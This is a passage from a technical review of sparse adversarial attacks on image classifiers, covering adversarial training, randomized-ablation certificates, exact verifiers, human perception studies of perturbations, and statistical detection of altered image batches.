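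Training against ℓ1 changes helps more than the other dense methods, which makes sense because ℓ1 attacks already concentrate their changes on a few features. The network in the PGD0 row was 56.0% accurate against PGD0, the attack it was trained on, but only 2.4% accurate against sAA. Training on this weak sparse attack therefore did worse than ℓ1 training, which uses no sparse attack.

sAT and sTRADES run Sparse-PGD for 20 iterations on every batch of training images. sAT then updates the network's weights to classify the altered images correctly. sTRADES uses a loss called TRADES, which rewards correct answers on the unaltered images and penalises differences between the network's predictions before and after the attack. With 20 iterations per update, training takes roughly twenty times as much computation as usual, and Zhong and colleagues say this makes it hard to use on very large datasets.

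They also changed Sparse-PGD for this purpose. Choosing at random between its projected and unprojected gradients for each batch gave sTRADES a robust accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 41.5% using only the projected gradient and 39.4% using only the unprojected one. The attack also waits ten iterations instead of three before it redraws a mask that has stopped changing, since frequent redraws waste iterations in a short run.

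The budget used in training mattered as much. These are the robust accuracies of sTRADES at k = 20 for different training budgets:

| Pixels the attack may change in training | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy at k = 20 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 |

The best training budget is 120 pixels, which is six times the test budget and 12% of the image. A 20-step attack often picks the wrong pixels, but it is more likely to include the ones that matter if it can change 120.

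Testing with Sparse-PGD greatly overestimates the robustness of sAT and sTRADES, which were both trained on that attack. In the GRS experiments, Sparse-PGD left about 75% of images unbroken on sAT and 80% to 84% on sTRADES, while GRS left 34.8% and 58.0%. Running sAA as well as GRS lowers the sAT figure to 31.9%. Even so, both networks are far more robust at k = 20 than any other network in these comparisons.

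Networks trained with sAT are about 9 points less accurate on unaltered images than an undefended network of similar size, and those trained with sTRADES are about 4 points less accurate. But on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, Zhong and colleagues' sAT network classified 86.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.0% for the undefended one, although they tested only 500 images. Under sAA at k = 200, the sAT network's accuracy was 61.2% and the undefended one's was zero. On traffic signs, both networks were nearly perfect on unaltered images, and at k = 600 the sAT network was still 85.4% accurate, compared with 0.3% for the undefended one.

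### Why this training is fragile

Zhong and colleagues describe sAT as relatively unstable to train, and attempts to reduce its computation can fail completely. Cutting the 20 attack steps to one leaves sAT with no robust accuracy, because a single step picks the wrong pixels. In a later paper on fast training, they report that the same cut lowers the robust accuracy of sTRADES from 61.7% to 31.0%. sAT's failure is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. With a larger training budget of 120 pixels, one-step sAT still had no robust accuracy and classified only 32.5% of unaltered images correctly.

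Sparse overfitting also looks different from the dense kind. With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes, a network typically becomes perfectly robust to one-step attacks and loses all robustness to stronger ones within a few updates. In the sparse case, Zhong and colleagues saw accuracy on unaltered images swing widely throughout training, even in the final phase, when updates were small.

They trace the swings to the shape of the training loss. Let $\delta_1$ be the worst perturbation for weights $\theta_1$, and $\delta_2$ the worst one for slightly different weights $\theta_2$. If the network is smooth, the gradient that updates the weights changes by at most

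$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta,$$

where the three constants $L$ describe the network. The first term vanishes as the weights get closer together. The second need not, because a tiny change in the weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the worst one.

Under typical training budgets on CIFAR-10, that jump can be much larger for sparse changes. The Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations can be up to 1 under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, about 3.5 under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 6.9 under an ℓ1 limit of 24, and almost 27 when 120 pixels (360 features) can change. These are worst cases, and the bound is only an upper limit on the jump, but it is consistent with the instability and suggests smoothing the loss. Zhong and colleagues do so with the trade-off loss and with soft labels, which give some probability to classes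 other than the correct one. The trade-off loss is probably why one-step training works at all with sTRADES.

### Certificates from nearly blank images

All the figures so far are upper bounds. The main way to get a lower bound for a large network is to change how it classifies. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed making thousands of copies of an image, each with all but a few randomly chosen pixels blanked out. A base network trained on such images classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of those pixels.

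If an image has $N$ pixels, each copy shows $e$ of them and the attacker changes k, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{N-k}{e}\Big/\binom{N}{e}.$$

The attack leaves every other copy unchanged, so the base network gives it the same answer. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most Δ. If the winning class's share $p$ satisfies $p - \Delta > 0.5$, the class keeps its majority after any change of k pixels. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the attack.

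MNIST has 784 pixels, and the best setting there showed 45. Suppose that 9,100 of 10,000 copies of a digit vote for "3". Allowing for sampling error, the true share is at least about 0.905 with 95% confidence. The certificate then depends on the budget:

| k | Δ | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.51 | impossible |

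The answer "3" is certified for any change of up to 8 pixels. At 12 pixels, even a unanimous vote would not certify it, because more than half of the copies might show a changed pixel.

Showing fewer pixels makes Δ smaller but leaves the base network less to work with. On MNIST, copies with 5 visible pixels gave an accuracy of 32%, and copies with 100 gave 98.75% but a median certificate of only 4 pixels. These are the settings with the best median certificates, counting misclassified images as failures:

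| Dataset | Pixels shown | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy by voting | Median certified pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The ImageNet median is low mainly because the network misclassifies 39% of unaltered images. On the images it gets right, the median certificate is 33 pixels, and the maximum possible at this setting is 34. Since the base network's votes are already close to unanimous on most of these images, improving its accuracy would help more than improving the votes.

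These certificates are strong compared with attack results on other networks. At least half of the ImageNet test images are provably safe against any 16-pixel change, while a 20-pixel attack reduces the undefended ResNet-50 to 17.2% accuracy. The defense lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 points on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and requires 10,000 passes through the network for every prediction.

The gap between the bounds is still wide. Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier with a black-box attack and needed to change a median of 31 pixels, while the certified median was 8. The attack was not designed for a voting classifier, and they ran it on only 275 images, so the true median could be anywhere between the two.

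A better formula can't close much of this gap. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that a slightly refined version of the certificate is the best possible for a single predicted class, if only the vote shares are known. Some base network with the same shares would have its predicted class lose or tie if one more pixel changed than the certificate allows. Larger certificates therefore need either a better base network or some knowledge of how it behaves beyond its vote shares.

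They also extended the certificate to the claim that the correct class stays among the top few answers. With 50 visible pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence, they certified these shares of 500 test images:

| Pixels changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, correct class first | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
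| CIFAR-10, correct class in top three | 88.6% | 86.0% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet, correct class first | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet, correct class in top three | 74.0% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 69.2% |

For a single class, the improvement over Levine and Feizi was about 2 to 4 points, and it came from estimating the vote shares more accurately. The refined formula made a negligible difference.

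When an attacker can change five pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, the voting classifier provably has at least 63.6% accuracy, while an attack lowers the accuracy of the network trained against ℓ∞ changes to 45.2% or less. The voting classifier is therefore more robust at this budget, although it is less accurate on unaltered images.

Blanking out pixels works much better than adding Gaussian noise for certifying a classifier against sparse changes, though noise is the usual method for ℓ2 changes. Changing five colour pixels from black to white produces an ℓ2 change of almost 3.9, which is large for a Gaussian-noise certificate. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, Gaussian-noise certificates for the top class covered no images at five pixels on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The same method's certificates for the top three classes covered 0.4% of images on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% on ImageNet.

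*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines the two kinds of certificate for inputs made of text and an image, where the attacker may edit a few words or word fragments and also make a small dense change to the image. Allowing a single text edit made certified accuracy fall much faster as the image change grew.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

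A verifier tries to prove that a network is robust as it stands, without voting. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels of an MNIST digit, and each chosen pixel can take any value. To avoid checking these sets one by one, verifiers replace each nonlinear unit with straight lines above and below it, which gives a linear function that never exceeds the true margin. Changing one pixel lowers this function by at most the size of the pixel's coefficient times the distance it can move in the harmful direction. The lowest value over all changes of k pixels is therefore the value at the original image minus the k largest of these reductions. If that lowest value is positive, no k-pixel change can fool the network. If it is negative, the bound may be too loose, and the verifier has to divide the problem into smaller ones.

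Two earlier verifiers, Calzone and CoVerD, cover the image with overlapping blocks of pixels, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. For pairs among four pixels A, B, C and D, the three blocks ABC, ABD and ACD are enough. Originally these verifiers let the attacker change every pixel in a block, which is far more than the k pixels the budget allows. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) limits the attacker to at most k pixels inside the block. This gives tighter bounds, and an improved CoVerD uses bounds of this kind. If a block still can't be verified, the verifier splits it into smaller blocks, down to k pixels, and passes any that remain unverified to an exact but slow solver.

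*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added a second way of dividing the problem. Its verifier can start from a partial choice, such as changing pixel A and up to four other pixels anywhere. If it proves that case, it has covered every set of five pixels that contains A. If not, it specifies a second pixel and tries again.

Fixing some of the pixels to be changed tightens the bound on how much an attack can lower the margin. In the four-feature classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1), if each feature can rise by 1, two changes lower the margin by at most 4 + 2 = 6. If one of the two must be the third feature, they lower it by at most 4 + 1 = 5. FocusBranch first tests a sample of cases to decide where to start.

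Deng and colleagues tried to break each image with the σ-zero attack before trying to prove it safe, so their results give both bounds for the same network. Each entry shows how many of 100 test images the verifier proved safe and how many the attack had failed to break. A single number means that the two agree:

| Pixels changed | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional |
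| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 94 | 83 |
| 3 | 89 | 84 | 66 |
| 4 | 85 | 74 | 58 |
| 5 | 70 to 73 | 67 | 34 to 49 |
| 6 | 49 to 61 | 55 to 62 | 18 to 45 |

Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Where the bounds meet, the robust accuracy on these images is known exactly, which no attack could establish alone, and σ-zero succeeded on every image that can be attacked within the budget. The bounds separate quickly once the budget passes four or five pixels, because the verifier reaches its limit of 30 minutes per image.

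Across the 11 networks tested at k = 5, FocusBranch proved the safety of 641 of the 740 images that might still be safe, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original CoVerD. Part of the gain comes from processing many cases at once on a GPU, which the improved CoVerD cannot do. At k = 6, FocusBranch proved the safety of 367 of 646 images.

These networks are tiny by current standards. The ones tested beyond three pixels have 384 to 4,504 units, and some, including the fully connected one in the table, had been trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images on one small network at k = 3, and proved robustness for four of the five that no known attack had broken. A ResNet or a transformer on ImageNet can only be tested with attacks unless the developer accepts voting, so the curves in the first two tables have no matching lower bound.

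## Whether people notice sparse changes

A budget of 20 pixels limits how many pixels an attacker changes, but not how visible the changes are. Papers on sparse attacks often describe their results as imperceptible, which can mean that a person still recognises what the picture shows, that a person doesn't notice any alteration, or that some computed distance between the original and altered images is small.

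Suppose an attacker turns one pixel of a dark sky from black to white. In another copy of the photograph, the attacker changes 1,000 pixels by 1/255 in every channel. Anyone would recognise the sky in both copies. A careful viewer would probably spot the white dot (and might take it for a star), while a shift of one brightness level in 1,000 pixels is almost certainly invisible. The four sizes disagree about which copy is closer to the original:

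| Size | One white pixel | 1,000 pixels changed by 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0, in features | 3 | 3,000 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 11.8 |
| ℓ2 | 1.73 | 0.21 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.004 |

The white pixel is the smaller change by ℓ0 and ℓ1 size. It is the larger one by ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size, which probably matches what a viewer would see in this case.

### Recognising the digit

Papernot and colleagues require that an adversarial example still look like its original class to a person. They tested this for JSMA with 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants looked at MNIST digits, some of them altered, and said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

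Seventy-four participants recognised 97.4% of unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. Another 184 participants judged 1,707 images in which JSMA had raised varying numbers of pixels to full brightness. When JSMA had changed at most 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), they recognised 95% of the images as digits and named about 90% correctly. When it had changed more, they named only 71% correctly. Successful attacks change about 32 pixels on average, so most of the altered digits stay readable.

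The paper's summary goes further, concluding that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". The experiment doesn't support this, because neither question was about whether the image had been altered. A digit with 32 white specks on a black background can be easy to read and still look obviously altered.

In a third experiment, 203 participants judged 5,355 images in which the size of each change varied. They named unaltered digits and digits with changes of up to 0.7 per feature about equally well. At full strength, accuracy fell to 90% for raised pixels and 90.5% for lowered ones. However, JSMA has to change more features when each change is smaller.

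A sparse change can also alter what a person sees. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 40 people judged MNIST digits that the researchers had changed, under ℓ0 or ℓ∞ limits, to look like a different digit. The researchers made 100 of these images by algorithm and 50 by hand. When people did see a new digit, networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks tended to agree with them less often. If a pixel budget is large enough to turn one digit into another, a network is right to change its answer when that happens, but robust accuracy still counts the change as a failure.

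### Noticing that something changed

The most direct measurements of whether people notice perturbations come from *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks by pixel norms, half of them because other papers did. They tested whether any such norm matches human perception.

They used three ImageNet photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) of 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time and stopped when they first saw a difference. They could step back to the original at any point. For each photograph there were ten kinds of change:

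- Eight were hand-made patterns that moved 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 features by the same amount, towards the middle of their range and by at most 128 of 255 levels.
- Two came from dense attacks, a one-step gradient attack and PGD.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

If people judged images by one of these norms, they would notice every kind of change to a given photograph at the same size. The median sizes at which they did notice, in brightness levels, were far apart:

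| Norm | Photograph | Change | Median size when noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all channels | 8,928 |
| ℓ1 | Panda | One-step attack | 1,068,581 |
| ℓ2 | Macaw | PGD | 1,049 |
| ℓ2 | Macaw | Every feature, equally | 4,402 |
| ℓ∞ | Cat | Block of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | Cat | Block of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |

The ℓ0 size, or number of changed features, does not alone determine whether people notice a perturbation. People noticed changes to 288 features only once the changes were large enough. When only a single red value differed, many participants gave up without seeing anything, even when it had changed by 128 levels.

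Changing the exponent $p$ does not make ℓp size a reliable guide to what people notice. Changing $s$ features by $a$ levels each gives an ℓp size of $a\,s^{1/p}$, so if this size determined visibility, two patterns with the same $s$ would become visible at the same $a$. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, but at 37 levels when the 288 values lay around the eyes. On the panda, they noticed 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but 96 whole pixels (also 288 features) at 31. The panda result matters for attacks with a pixel budget, because changing all three channels of a pixel counts the same as changing one but is probably easier to see.

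The ℓ3 size fitted best of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, although much variation remained. By that measure, the white pixel in the dark sky is a change about 25 times as large as the 1,000 faint ones combined.

The participants knew that a change was coming and could compare the altered image with the original, so people who see only the altered image would probably notice less. The sparse patterns were also scattered dots, not the output of an attack. An attack chooses pixels and colours for their effect on the network, so its changes may be easier or harder to see.

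Other studies also find that norms predict human judgement poorly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), participants saw a source image next to up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. On average, the participants' choices differed from each other by less than one image and from the ℓ1 ranking by more than one.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test of four dense attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 altered images and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's and about 30% of each of the other two's. These figures are only relative, since everyone had to pick half the images, but they show that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

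In a separate test with equal numbers of altered and clean images, participants flagged 42% of the altered ones at a limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At the lower limit they also made more mistakes on the clean images, which suggests that they were partly guessing.

None of these studies showed people the output of a sparse attack and asked whether anyone had altered the image, so the evidence on whether people notice these attacks is indirect.

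### Putting changes where they are harder to see

A changed pixel stands out in a flat area, such as a clear sky, and blends in where neighbouring pixels already differ, as in grass. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, which introduced CornerSearch and PGD0, therefore makes sparse changes less visible by allowing larger changes where the image varies more locally.

A simple version would limit each change to the standard deviation of the feature and its two neighbours. If all three values are 0.10, as in a dark sky, the standard deviation is zero and the feature can't change, so this rule would forbid the white pixel in the sky. If the values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.16, and the feature can change by up to that much.

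GreedyFool, an attack by Dong and colleagues, uses a learned distortion map to favor pixels where the map predicts that a change will be hard to see. With the map, the attack changes about 29% more pixels, and only a test with viewers could show whether people notice the changes less. In Sen and colleagues' cat image, people noticed changes around the eyes much sooner than changes elsewhere, which supports the general idea that location matters.

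Another approach is to make the largest changes smaller. Heshmati and colleagues argue that an attack that minimises only the number of changed pixels ignores how strong the changes are, so people can often see them. Their attack ATOS has an optional penalty that approximates the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. The penalty pushes each change towards zero with a strength proportional to $e^{p|\delta_i|}$, where $p$ is a setting. For $p = 20$ and changes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the largest gets 88% of the push, the middle one 12% and the smallest almost none. The attacker doesn't have to limit the size of the changes in advance for each image.

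Heshmati and colleagues concede that imperceptible examples are hard to make for robust networks. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) similarly notes that dense attacks leave visible artefacts when they have to fool robust networks reliably.

### Capping each change in an ℓ1 attack

In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues measured how much less effective an ℓ1 attack becomes when they capped the change to each feature. They tested caps from 64/255 down to 2/255, keeping the ℓ1 limit fixed at 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 20 on ImageNet.

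A cap on the change to each feature forces an attack to change more features if it uses its whole ℓ1 limit. With an ℓ1 limit of 4, an attack could change 4 features by 1 each, but with a cap of 32/255 it needs at least 32 features, and with a cap of 2/255 at least 510. The effective support, roughly the number of features that carry most of the change, measures this spread.

The main experiment ran three attacks on six normally trained networks, which gives 18 settings. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all of them, and the medians were:

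- The attacks kept 97% of their original success rate.
- The largest change to any feature fell by 80%.
- The effective support rose by 177%, so it nearly tripled.

The 97% is partly a result of how Shirian and colleagues chose the caps, since in each setting they took the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's success. The informative result is how tight the caps could be. The original attack is also sometimes a weak baseline. On the ImageNet transformer, ℓ1-APGD with the chosen cap of 4/255 reached 106% of its original success, but only 85% of its success with a looser cap of 32/255, which fooled the network on 78.75% of images.

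The capped attack was still less concentrated when the uncapped attack was rerun on the same images with exactly the total change that the capped attack had used. The difference therefore does not arise simply because the capped attack uses less of its limit. For ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet convolutional network, the median largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it, and the effective support was about 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it.

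They also computed LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of how different a pair of images looks. A lower value means that the altered image is closer to the original. These are medians for the same ImageNet network:

| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | LPIPS, uncapped | LPIPS, capped | DISTS, uncapped | DISTS, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.4% | 85.5% | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 0.0194 | 0.0074 |
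| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% | 83.7% | 0.0098 | 0.0073 | 0.0126 | 0.0104 |
| FMN-ℓ1 | 8/255 | 90.1% | 88.6% | 0.0041 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | 0.0044 |

Both distances also fell when the comparison included only images on which the attack succeeded both with and without the cap. The choice of attack mattered as much as the cap. FMN-ℓ1 without a cap had lower distances than ℓ1-APGD with one, presumably because FMN-ℓ1 searches for the smallest perturbation that works, while ℓ1-APGD can perturb up to its limit.

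Shirian and colleagues caution that lower LPIPS and DISTS values don't establish that people can't see the changes. Sen and colleagues' results support this caution. They measured the distance between a network's internal representations of the original and altered images when people noticed the change. For the macaw image, the median distance was 13.6 for PGD but 1.8 for changes to 288 scattered red values. Attacks are designed to change what the network computes, so a distance based on a network's representations may not match what people see. LPIPS and DISTS are more refined than Sen and colleagues' distance, but they could have the same problem.

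The pattern was weaker on adversarially trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 changes, ℓ1-APGD could still work with a cap of 32/255. On a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, both attacks needed a cap of 64/255, and the largest change fell by only 9% for ℓ1-APGD and 1% for SLIDE.

On two transformers trained against ℓ∞ changes, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. SLIDE lost no more than 5% with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, but the ImageNet figure means little because SLIDE fooled that network on only 6% of images, about 44 in all. A likely explanation is that ℓ∞ training teaches a network to withstand small changes everywhere, so large changes to a few features work better.

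### Few large changes or many small ones

Sen and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how much total change an attacker gives up by changing only a few pixels while trying not to be seen. On the panda image, people noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels when each channel had moved by 31 levels, a total of 8,928. They noticed the dense one-step attack when the average feature had moved by about 4 levels, a total of more than a million. The dense attack can therefore make about 120 times as much total change before people notice.

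To lower a linear classifier's margin as much as the dense perturbation does, the 96 pixels would need weights about 120 times the average. A sparse attacker can choose the pixels with the largest weights, but even those are unlikely to be that large. An attacker who wants to avoid notice should therefore usually spread the change over many pixels, while concentrating it makes sense when the aim is to change as few features as possible, as when editing a program's yes-or-no properties.

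Published attacks show the same trade-off. EAD reduces the total change by making a few changes much larger, and GreedyFool needs far more pixels when each can change only slightly.

A capped ℓ1 attack at 4/255 changes no feature by more than the amount at which people noticed the dense one-step attack on the panda, and it changes far fewer features. Most people would probably miss such a perturbation even next to the original, although Shirian and colleagues did not test this. Attacks with small pixel budgets change each chosen pixel much more. Sparse-RS sets every channel of a changed pixel to 0 or 1, often a move of more than 100 levels, so its 50 changed pixels on an ImageNet photograph are probably visible to anyone who looks closely.

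### Detection by statistical test

Software can look for alterations that people miss. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their adversarial digits than in clean ones, as one would expect of white specks on a black background. They warned that this might not hold for other kinds of images.

A more general method, from June 2026, tests a batch of images at once. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare the batch with a reference set of clean images by means of two statistics, both computed from the classifier's internal features:

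- **Variance discrepancy** compares how widely the features spread within each set. It takes one minus the average similarity between pairs of images. If that is 0.40 for the clean set and 0.25 for the batch, the statistic is the squared difference, 0.0225.
- **Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** adds random noise to each image many times and compares how the features respond. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where the features should be less stable.

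USAD combines the two. It then pools the clean images and the batch, randomly splits the pool many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. It flags the batch as adversarial if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, which keeps false alarms on clean batches at about 5%.

On CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 adversarial images, USAD and the variance statistic alone each detected Sparse-PGD almost every time, at budgets from 10 to 100 pixels. They did nearly as well against ℓ1-APGD, where the variance statistic's lowest detection rate was 97.7%, at an ℓ1 limit of 10. The covariance statistic alone detected only 23% of batches at that limit and 72% at a limit of 30. In a test on 65 videos, the method detected 81.5% of those altered by a sparse video attack, with no false alarms.

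Such a test can detect changes too small for people to see. USAD detected every batch of dense PGD examples when changes were limited to 3/255, and about two thirds of batches when the limit was 1/255.

The sparse attacks in these experiments were the ordinary versions, which ignore the detector. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and subtracts its statistic from the loss the attack maximises, but with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 rather than sparse ones. With ten images per batch, this attack cut the detection rate from 100% to 18.6% for the variance statistic and to 81.8% for USAD. USAD's rate rose to 99.8% with 20 images, while the variance statistic's reached only 61.4% with 50. The variance statistic, which on its own did best against sparse attacks, was therefore easier to evade than USAD, and its results may not hold against a sparse attacker who knows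 about it.

The test also needs several adversarial images at once. When only 10 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, USAD detected 35% of batches and the variance statistic 78%, again for dense changes of 4/255. A positive result applies to the whole batch, so the defender needs another method to find the altered images. It can also be a false alarm, because a harmless change in the kind of images users send may shift the same statistics.
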